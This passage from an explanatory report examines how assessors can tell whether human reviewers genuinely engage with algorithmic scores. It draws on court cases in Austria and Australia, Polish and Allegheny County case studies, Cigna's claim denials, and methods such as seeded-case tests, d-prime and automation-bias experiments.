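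The requirement for independent reasons is useful because it applies when the judge agrees with the score, which makes agreeing more work. California's SB 947 does something similar for employers by requiring corroboration. The warnings are weaker because they give a judge grounds to doubt a particular score but no way to work out how far to discount it.

A trial judge has much more freedom than a caseworker. No supervisor countersigns the sentence, and judges must give reasons whichever way they decide. But Wisconsin elects its trial judges, and voters are more likely to hear about a released offender who commits another crime than about one who stayed in prison unnecessarily. The trial judge in this case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people can't reliably tell what caused their own decisions.

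### The Austrian employment service

Austrian courts spent almost five years on whether advisers' right to overrule a score was enough to keep human judgement in the decision. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a statistical model called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. The model used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, education, health impairments and care duties, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. AMS wanted to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. People in the lowest group would have lost access to expensive specialised training.

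Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then make the final decision. The data protection authority still banned the system in August 2020, before AMS could make it compulsory nationwide. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but pointed out that the guidelines weren't legally binding. It also argued that shorter consultations could lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

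The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines and training, and treated whether staff would follow them as a separate question.

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) overturned that judgment two weeks after the EU ruling in SCHUFA. It held that advisers' right to make the final decision did not settle the matter, because the bank in SCHUFA had also made the final decision about the loan. Training might justify assuming that advisers didn't rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had made no specific findings about what else advisers would consider, or how much weight it would carry, so the lower court had to reconsider the case.

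On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes the court's finding that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker first and look for things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result, and managers monitored corrections so they could intervene if an adviser accepted scores routinely.

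This is a good design, and the monitoring is the best part because it draws a manager's attention to automatic agreement instead of disagreement. The ruling is weaker evidence of what advisers would have done under pressure. AMS had run a pilot but never introduced the compulsory system, so the court was mostly assessing instructions and safeguards. PPC Land reports no finding on the length of consultations, which had been one of the authority's better arguments.

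The September 2025 judgment is the latest ruling in the dispute. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) has since restated the same legal test in a credit-scoring case. AMS won too late to benefit, because it had deleted all its AMAS data in 2020. VOL.AT quotes the head of AMS as saying that it will not revive the project.

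### Polish clerks and American call workers

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a similar system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The clerk asked questions from a computer, which offered a fixed set of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. HIIG reports that 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third.

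Polish clerks could accept or refuse each profile the tool produced. They changed just under 1 in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The main reason was that they had no time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry called the tool advisory but also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions, so clerks had reason to think changing a profile would be unwelcome.

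Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that profiling excluded many unemployed people from support programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, called for such a right. In the model's terms, the absence of appeals lowers *a*, because a clerk who accepts a wrong profile will seldom hear about it again. Together, a low *a*, a shortage of time and a fear of supervisors are enough to ensure that clerks override hardly any profiles, even when they see the mistakes.

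The clerks' reported reasons are better evidence than the low override rate. The rate doesn't prove that clerks were approving wrong profiles, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how many profiles were wrong.

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to compare call workers' decisions with known errors in a score. The workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

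For some time, the tool miscalculated some inputs, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores call workers had seen. After excluding reports where the workers had no choice, they had data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

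Call workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. So they rejected the label fairly often, and more often when it was wrong. The difference is modest, and some of the mislabelled cases may have needed investigation anyway.

Call workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases shown as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that were investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When scores were too high, call workers made a clear correction only in the top band.

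Many refusals in the top band needed approval, so the extra step evidently did not prevent them. Asking a supervisor for approval may be a small burden if the supervisor is nearby and willing to agree. An assessor should therefore find out how an approval step works before counting it as an obstacle.

The county's call workers and the Polish clerks all had the formal power to disagree, but they seem to have differed in almost everything else. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons for the call workers' success: they could check the underlying records, which still held the correct information; they had time to do so; and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations, because the fault wasn't an experiment and they could not vary the working conditions.

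The difference between the two outputs probably matters too. A Polish clerk received a finished profile and had to refuse it to get a different result. A call worker received a number and, if it was below the mandatory level, still had to decide what to do. Mistakes also have very different consequences. A call worker who dismisses a report about a child in danger may have to live with a tragedy, and so has a strong personal reason to look beyond a reassuring score.

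Because of these differences, the gap between Poland's 1% and the 34% of mandatory labels that call workers rejected is not a valid measure of how free reviewers were to decide otherwise. The comparison does support a warning, which De-Arteaga and colleagues also note, that call workers who join after the tool's introduction may never learn to decide without it. An interviewer at the welfare office could usefully ask the caseworker when they last decided a case like this without seeing a score.

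### Should it be easy to disagree?

There is a reasonable case for making overrides difficult. Statistical models often predict better than experts, and people who see a model's prediction still tend to do worse than the model alone. Overrides can also be unfair. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Allegheny County showed no comparable racial difference in willingness to follow the tool, but other offices can't assume they will get the same result.

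If the welfare office believes its score is better than its caseworkers' judgement, it can restrict overrides. It should then admit that the system makes the decision and accept the legal duties that follow. It can't reasonably discourage caseworkers from disagreeing and also rely on their signatures to avoid those duties.

Most offices will want something in between, where caseworkers can disagree but not on a whim. The caseworker could write two or three sentences explaining her decision, whether she suspends or releases, and a supervisor could review a random selection of both. This would still reveal bad overrides, as well as bad suspensions, which the office currently has little chance of noticing.

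## Did the reviewer engage with this case?

The first three conditions are about what the caseworker was able to do, so an assessor can test them on any day with a screen, a manual and some closed files. The fourth, engagement, is about what she did with one applicant's file before she signed. An assessor can test it only with evidence from that case, and much of that evidence is lost unless the office records it at the time.

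A reviewer can engage with a case and still agree with the system. She may weigh a file for ten minutes and then suspend the payment, as the score recommended. A colleague who rubber-stamps the same recommendation will record the same decision. Patterns across hundreds of files can help to distinguish the two reviewers, but an applicant who appeals wants to know whether anyone thought about her file.

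### Six kinds of evidence

No court or regulator seems to have ranked the traces a reviewer leaves. The ranking below orders them by how hard each would be to leave without thinking about the case.

| Evidence, weakest first | How to produce it without thinking | How an assessor can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Sign a whole batch | A bare approval may follow careful work |
| Time on screen | Leave the file open over lunch | A short visit may follow a long phone call |
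| Documents opened | Click through all of them | She may have read them on paper |
| Case-specific reasons | Have a language model draft them | Terse reasons may conceal a careful decision |
| View recorded before seeing the output | Enter the same view every time | She may have dropped it on seeing the score |
| Further enquiries | Send everyone the same letter | A complete file may need no enquiry |

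Time on screen and access logs are mainly useful for disproving engagement. If a 12-page file was open for eight seconds, nobody read it on that screen. A file open for forty minutes may have been read, or the reviewer may have been away from the desk.

Recording the caseworker's view before she sees the output is weaker evidence in offices like this one, because she receives only flagged files and so knows the system has flagged an application before she sees its score. Her first view is much better evidence if the office mixes some unflagged applications into her queue without telling her which are which.

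Further enquiries rank highest as evidence of engagement because they involve someone outside the office, such as an employer who confirms a man's hours. They count only if the reviewer asked because of a doubt about this case, and if the answer arrived before the decision and could have changed it. An office shouldn't reward enquiries for their own sake, because applicants will then have to look for documents that nobody needs.

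The ranking isn't a points system. If a caseworker signs a thoughtful page of reasons 15 seconds after first opening the file, the page is very poor evidence that she engaged with the case, unless she had already seen the file somewhere else.

### When a language model drafts the reasons

Written reasons used to be decent evidence that a reviewer had engaged with a case, because the writer had to know something about the case to describe it. A language model with access to the file can now take a few seconds to draft reasons that include the applicant's name, three dates and a sympathetic remark about her children. Even if the draft is accurate, it shows only that the software processed the file and, once signed, that the caseworker approved the draft.

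Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a more demanding standard for recorded reasons. Each important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The standard is meant for people who delegate work to AI agents, but it suits caseworkers too. A caseworker might write, "Suspended because the employer confirmed full-time hours; I would have continued payment if the hours had ended in May." A third party can check that condition against the file, whereas "Suspended because of an income discrepancy" gives no such condition.

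A language model can easily invent a condition that would have changed the decision, but if the record states one, an assessor can at least check it. Lumbroso suggests giving the record to a second reader, changing a fact, and seeing whether the reader can predict what the decision-maker does. On the day of the decision, an assessor could take away the draft, ask the caseworker what would have changed her mind, and compare her answer with the documents. If the assessor waits a month, an honest caseworker may have forgotten after handling another 135 files.

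The law professor Adam Samaha has doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" of this kind. Pasquale reports that Samaha thinks rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that even random audits cost money, and that the people who want audits often can't impose them. These are better reasons to audit a small sample than to do nothing.

### Forty-three minutes for 700 pages

Australian courts have long had to judge whether human officials engaged with a case. An official with a duty to consider something must apply "an active intellectual process" to it, in the words of *Tickner v Chapman*, the sacred-site case described earlier. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia had unusually precise evidence of timing.

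At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men, Taulahi and Carrascalao, and ordered their immediate release from detention. Officials rushed to get new cancellations to the minister before the men got out. They emailed his office about 370 pages on Carrascalao at 7:37 pm and about 330 pages on Taulahi at 7:43. The minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8:18 and Carrascalao's at 8:25. The judges calculated that he had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, allowing five minutes to print and collate each bundle.

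The minister didn't necessarily have to read all 700 pages. The judges accepted that ministers could use accurate and sufficiently full summaries, but warned that an argument may lose its force in a summary. The department's two submissions and the two drafts of his reasons came to 41 pages, which he could have read at about a page a minute. The judges still found the time too short because he also had to decide whether he needed the attachments, the men had no right to be heard first, the consequences for their families were serious, and he had last looked at the cases seven or eight months earlier.

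Officials had written his reasons in advance, had given him no draft for the opposite outcome, and got the reasons back signed without alteration. The reasons repeatedly used the words "noted" and "considered" about particular matters, and he had also signed a printed statement that he had considered all the information. The judges accepted that he might have believed what he signed, but his belief couldn't settle the matter because he hadn't had enough time to consider the information. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their conclusion.

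The court said that it wouldn't lightly find a failure to engage, and that the men had to prove it with clear evidence. It rejected a narrower complaint that the minister had paid only lip service to the short representations from Carrascalao's lawyer. Donnelly (2018) finds it paradoxical that the judges held that the minister hadn't engaged with the cases overall, yet went to some lengths to show that he had engaged in part. This seems less odd given that forty-three minutes is ample time to read a letter of a few pages but too little for two bulky files.

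Two cases about another visa holder, Chetcuti, confirm that no fixed number of minutes is enough. In 2019 he won an appeal in the Federal Court of Australia, where he argued that the minister had considered his case for no more than 11 minutes. The minister then decided again, taking about an hour. In 2020 the Federal Court found that the minister had not failed to engage with the case, although Chetcuti pointed to several errors in the reasons.

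All three men faced removal from the country where they lived, and Parliament had required the minister to decide personally. A caseworker with a short benefit file needs far less time, but the same method works. The assessor establishes the earliest she could have received the file and when she signed, then asks what she needed to read in between to decide this case.

### A letter that nobody had read

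An official letter can contain a decision that nobody has made. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 and stating that this sum included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it was sent, and according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, he couldn't have customised the text. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid. More than a year later, the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest.

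Pintarich argued that the letter had already recorded a decision in his favour. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the trial judge disagreed because neither the letter nor the circumstances showed any deliberation by the officer. On appeal, two of three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that there had been no decision. They accepted that the letter naturally read as a full settlement, but found that nobody had reached a conclusion about his request.

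Justice Kerr dissented. An authorised officer had dealt with the request and sent a letter that any reader would take for a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law to let the office disown the letter because of what the officer had been thinking. He also doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, given how much officials now depend on automated systems. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

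The majority's reasoning supports an assessor who refuses to treat a well-written letter as evidence that someone thought about the case. But it also let the tax office benefit from its own officer's inattention, which is an uncomfortable result. The assessor can find that nobody considered the applicant's request and still recommend that the office keep the promise in its letter.

### Uber and Ola

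A platform company knows far more than a driver about what happened before it closed his account. The men in Carrascalao could prove their case only because officials had to hand over timestamped emails.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that specialist staff then investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role in the disputed deactivations was much more than symbolic. The drivers had received standard messages, and Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

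That is a sensible approach to evidence. A description of a review procedure shows what employees should do, and only Uber could have shown what they did in these cases. The companion ruling on Ola is less useful here because it mainly concerned Ola's fraud scores, earnings profiles and pay deductions, and what the company had to tell drivers about them.

The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 fine against Uber concerned processes with even less human involvement. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the temporary and permanent deactivations for which it fined Uber. Uber disputes that the permanent ones were automated, according to Reuters' *Netherlands*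 (2026).

An assessor will learn more from the 2023 judgment than from the regulator's decision. No human was involved in the process the regulator examined, so it did not have to decide how much thought a human must give. The appeal judges examined a process that included employees and found their involvement too limited.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check the tests and procedures on a claim against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover them. Where they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty at a time.

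An average of 1.2 seconds per claim allows for very few careful reviews. At that rate, 100 claims take two minutes, so a doctor who spent two minutes on one of them would have no time for the other 99.

Cigna replied that the report was biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine, relatively cheap procedures, that it didn't use AI, and that nobody went without care, because the review took place after treatment. Some of this is fair, since a doctor has little to weigh if a test is never covered for a particular diagnosis. But a patient can still face a bill for treatment she has already had, and in defending the tool, Cigna didn't explain what the doctors contributed by signing. If the matching rule was enough to settle a claim, Cigna could have said that a rule had settled it.

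Patients brought a class action in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, partly because the patients' insurance plans assigned decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, and there seems to have been no trial or final ruling since.

Arizona has since made engagement an express duty for health insurers. Under House Bill 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a medical director must individually review a claim or a request for prior authorisation before the insurer denies it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

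This Arizona law is stricter than most of the rules in the first section, because a director who had the training and authority to review a claim, but didn't, would clearly break it. The breach would be harder to prove. Because the law says "solely", an insurer could argue that a director who glanced at the diagnosis code relied on more than the recommendation. The law apparently sets no minimum for what a review involves, so an assessor would still need the logs.

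### Designs that make people think first

Some of the better evidence in the ranking comes from software that also encourages engagement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such software in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

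The researchers tested three designs meant to interrupt quick agreement, which they called cognitive forcing. The first made people decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, the second made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they simply received a suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

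People's dislike of these designs matters because a caseworker who resents the extra step will learn to type one letter and move on. It may be wise to use the step only for files where a mistake would do serious harm.

Deciding first shows that a reviewer thought about the case, but it has another drawback. She may become attached to her first view. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

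The type of help matters too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his research on systems that give direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. People came to rely more on the direct answers over time, and those who did were less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. His summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it suggests that an office shouldn't judge a new tool by its first fortnight, when caseworkers are still checking everything.

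At the welfare office, a screen that supports deliberation might show "The payroll record is 40% above the form. Which document explains the gap?" instead of "Suspend". It should link to the payslips, because people need something to check. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had sources they could check or inconsistencies they could notice.

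### Two suspensions

Suppose the office now hides the score until a caseworker has recorded an initial judgement. The system recommends suspending two applicants, Daniel and Ruth, because their declared income is far below the payroll record. The caseworkers agree with both recommendations.

| Evidence | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes | Yes |
| Time on screen | 11 minutes | 34 minutes |
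| Documents opened | Application and two payslips | All seven, within 20 seconds |
| Reasons | Two sentences, typed by the caseworker | A page drafted by a language model, unedited |
| View before the output | "Could be another man with the same name. Check with employer." | "Agree" |
| Further enquiries | Phone call to the employer, answered before the decision | Standard letter; Ruth's reply came two days after the decision |

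The log shows that Ruth's caseworker clicked through the documents at 12:31 and did nothing more until she signed at 1:05. She also gave "Agree" as her first view, which is strange because she hadn't yet seen what she was agreeing with. An assessor who looked only at the time on screen and the length of the reasons would still prefer Ruth's file.

Daniel's caseworker wrote, "Employer confirms same man, full-time since June; he declared 16 hours. Would have continued payment if the record was someone else's." A colleague who reads this can predict what she would have done if the employer had never heard of Daniel. The assessor can also ask the employer whether the conversation took place.

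The reasons for suspending Ruth's benefit fill a page and include the words "having carefully considered all the documents". They never mention a letter from her employer explaining that the payroll figure includes a year's back pay, though it was one of those documents. The suspension might still be correct, since back pay can count as income under some benefit rules, but nobody appears to have asked whether it counted in her case.

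The assessor should ask Ruth's caseworker about this before recording a failure. The caseworker may have read the file on paper that morning, or dealt with Ruth's previous claim in the spring. If she says she discussed the back pay with Ruth by phone, the office's call log should show the call.

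## Measuring judgement across many cases

To learn how caseworkers usually handle flags, an assessor has to look at many decisions together. If the call log shows no call to Ruth, her caseworker failed to engage with that file, but the assessor still doesn't know whether the caseworker always works that way. Daniel's file doesn't show what is usual either, since a caseworker who rubber-stamps most flags may still phone an employer now and then. The ICO found both real review and rubber-stamping within a single recruitment process.

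### What an override rate can show

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the UK regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone isn't enough to flag a reviewer, because careful reviewers will also routinely agree with a system that is nearly always right.

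The override rate mixes three quantities:

r = w × h + (1 − w) × f

Here r is the override rate, w is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and f is the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose that 2% of a system's outputs are wrong and its reviewers reject 2% of all outputs. They may have rejected every wrong output and no right ones. But a reviewer who rejects one output in fifty at random, without reading them, will have the same override rate.

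An office that knows w can at least put an upper limit on h, because h can't exceed r / w. About 70% of the welfare office's flags are wrong. If its caseworkers release only 4 of the month's 135 flagged payments, they have caught at most 4 of the 95 wrong flags. The office can tell how bad this result is only because it independently checked a sample of flags. Researchers had no figure for w at the Polish job centres.

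The override rate works better as a warning sign than as a target. If it halves after a software update, or differs greatly between two caseworkers who receive similar files, someone should find out why. A minimum rate, which some managers will be tempted to set, can force staff to override correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and staff must override 10%. At least 80 of their 100 overrides will then be mistakes. A caseworker trying to meet the target will probably override the cases least likely to cause her trouble.

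### Running a seeded-case test

To separate h from f, the assessor needs cases with known answers. A seeded case is a test case with a known answer placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations, but gives almost no detail on how to run one.

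*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist takes little effort, but an office can tick every box without catching any errors. Empirical tests show whether oversight works, but they take time and expertise. For example, a fairly modest seeded-case test of 80 files, at 20 minutes each, takes about 27 hours of caseworkers' time, plus preparation.

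The assessor starts with closed files, because the office has had time to learn what was true in each case. The assessor then changes the names and other identifying details. The files should include both correct and incorrect flags. The incorrect flags should come from errors the system actually makes, such as using an address from an old register copy or a payroll record for another man with the same name. The errors should also vary in difficulty, because a test with only obvious errors would make the office's judgement look better than it is. If caseworkers also handle unflagged applications, a few of those should contain a problem the system missed.

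Next, the assessor must set the right answers before anyone takes the test. Two experienced officials decide each file separately without seeing the score, and the assessor drops any file on which they disagree. A flag counts as right only if the payment should have stopped. The officials also confirm that a careful caseworker could find the error in the file or by making an ordinary enquiry, since it would be unfair to count a miss when the only clue was in a database the caseworker can't open.

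The files then enter the normal queue, a few each week, with recent dates and the same layout as the other files. Phone calls are harder to handle, because a good caseworker will ring the employer. The number in the file must reach someone on the test team who knows what to say, or the most diligent caseworkers will be the first to discover the test.

The assessor must never plant a wrong flag in a live case, because it could stop someone's rent money. Seeded files should belong to fictitious applicants, the software should block any letters or payments, and the office should budget for the 27 hours so that real applicants don't wait longer. The office should tell caseworkers and their representatives that seeded cases exist, without saying which cases they are, and should use the results to judge the process, not to discipline individuals. A caseworker who could lose her job over a miss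 has a strong reason to reject anything that looks odd.

The office could borrow two scoring rules from a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Its researchers counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, and they scored the trainee's reading of the image separately from the treatment plan. A caseworker may write that a flag looks wrong but suspend the payment anyway. She noticed the error, so the assessor should look for something that kept her from departing from the score. The assessor should also decide in advance how to count an answer such as "phone first" and what result would be a failure, because, as Langer and colleagues warn, people can defend almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight.

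### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each receive 40 right flags and 40 wrong ones. Each team rejects 24 of the 80.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected (hit rate) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Right flags rejected (false-rejection rate) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.8 |

Team A rejects right and wrong flags equally often, so it does no better than chance at picking out the wrong ones. Team B is far more likely to reject a wrong flag than a right one.

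The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Imagine that each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of doubt about the flag, and that she rejects the flag when her doubt passes a personal cut-off. Wrong flags cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

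d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For Team B, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.77. For Team A, both values are −0.52 and the difference is zero. (The formula breaks down at 0% and 100%, so analysts often add half a case to each count.)

A team's override rate can change without the team getting better or worse at telling right flags from wrong ones. Suppose Team B became more cautious and rejected only 1% of right flags. With the same d′, it would reject about 29% of wrong ones, and its override rate on this test would be 15%. If it instead became bolder and rejected 20% of right flags, it would reject about 82% of wrong ones, and its override rate would be 51%. A manager who compared only override rates would see large differences between teams that judge flags equally well.

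A team can have a respectable d′ and still produce unacceptable results. In an ordinary month with 95 wrong flags, Team B would stop the payments of about 43 people who should have kept them, compared with about 67 for Team A. The assessor should report the hit rate and the false-rejection rate alongside d′, because some mistakes harm applicants and others harm taxpayers.

With only eighty files, chance can also affect the results considerably. The rough 95% margin of error for a share p of n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For 22 of 40, it is 15 percentage points, so Team B's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even this range is too narrow if the same caseworker handled many of the files or if many contained the same error. The test is large enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, but too small to rank six caseworkers who saw about 13 files each.

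A perfect result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers miss a share p of wrong outputs, the chance that they miss none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A team that catches all 40 seeded errors might still miss 7.5% of errors in the long run, or about seven wrongly flagged applicants a month.

### Did the output change the decision?

A caseworker who wrongly suspends a payment may have trusted the AI's flag, or she may have misread the payslips and would have suspended it anyway. The hit rate doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, the office has to record her view before she sees the AI's output, then compare it with that output and her final decision.

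Suppose a caseworker reviews 80 files this way, again with 40 right flags and 40 wrong ones. Before seeing the flags, she would continue payment on 30 of the files with wrong flags and 20 of the files with right flags. Her first view differs from the output in those 50 files.

| First view | Output | Final decision | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
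| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |

Her relative self-reliance is the share of correct first views she kept when the output was wrong, 18 of 30, or 60%. Her relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first views she corrected when the output was right, 15 of 20, or 75%. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the system scores 0% for self-reliance and 100% for AI reliance, and always ignoring it reverses those scores. For decisions about an amount, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first one. If she first awards €600, sees a recommendation of €800 and settles on €750, her weight of advice is 0.75.

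*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten compared only the AI's output with the final decision. In the example, that comparison would also attribute to the flag the ten wrong suspensions that the caseworker had planned from the start. Another ten experiments used the two measures above. The last two used all eight combinations of first view, output and final decision to assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

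The review found no consensus on which measures to use, so assessors have no standard threshold to apply. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. A test that measures only over-reliance would overrate a reviewer who is too sceptical of the AI. Twenty experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, seven used simulated AI, and most of the tasks had a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis conclude that people's ratings of their own trust in a system don't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

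### Withholding the output at random

People can become attached to a recorded first view, so an office may prefer to hide the AI's output in a random sample of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. Random selection matters because caseworkers would otherwise hide the output on easy files, or managers would show it on hard ones.

Suppose the system would flag 200 applications. The office shows the flag on 100 and sends the other 100 to the same caseworkers without the flag, mixed with applications that the system didn't flag. In each group of 100, 30 payments should stop and 70 should continue.

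| | Flag shown | Flag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly suspended | 28 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Wrongly suspended | 52 of 70 | 15 of 70 |
| All suspensions | 80 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The flag raises the suspension rate by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. It leads caseworkers to stop eight more payments that should stop and 37 more that shouldn't. From the totals alone, the assessor could tell only that the flag strongly influences decisions. The assessor needs the right answers to see that most of this influence is harmful. Even with them, the assessor can't tell which of the 52 wrongly suspended applicants would have kept their payments without the flag.

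Withholding the score is easiest to justify where payment continues until someone decides, since the people whose scores are hidden lose nothing while they wait. It would be hard to defend if the score warned of danger to a child. The design also misses slower effects, because a caseworker who has used the system for three years may have learned to judge cases the way it scores them, even when the score is hidden.

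*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live medical care, came close to this design. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with the notes of doctors without that help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors hadn't simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring, but if the chatbot usually suggested what a doctor would have written anyway, copying and independent thought would produce much the same notes. Seeding errors in the chatbot's assessments would show which of the two had happened.

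### What happens when the output is wrong

In the best-known experiment on seeded errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at brain scans with and without AI. The table shows the share of mammograms rated correctly in the larger study and the share of scans rated unremarkable when the AI raised a false alarm in the smaller one.

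| Readers' experience | Mammograms: right suggestion | Mammograms: wrong suggestion | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

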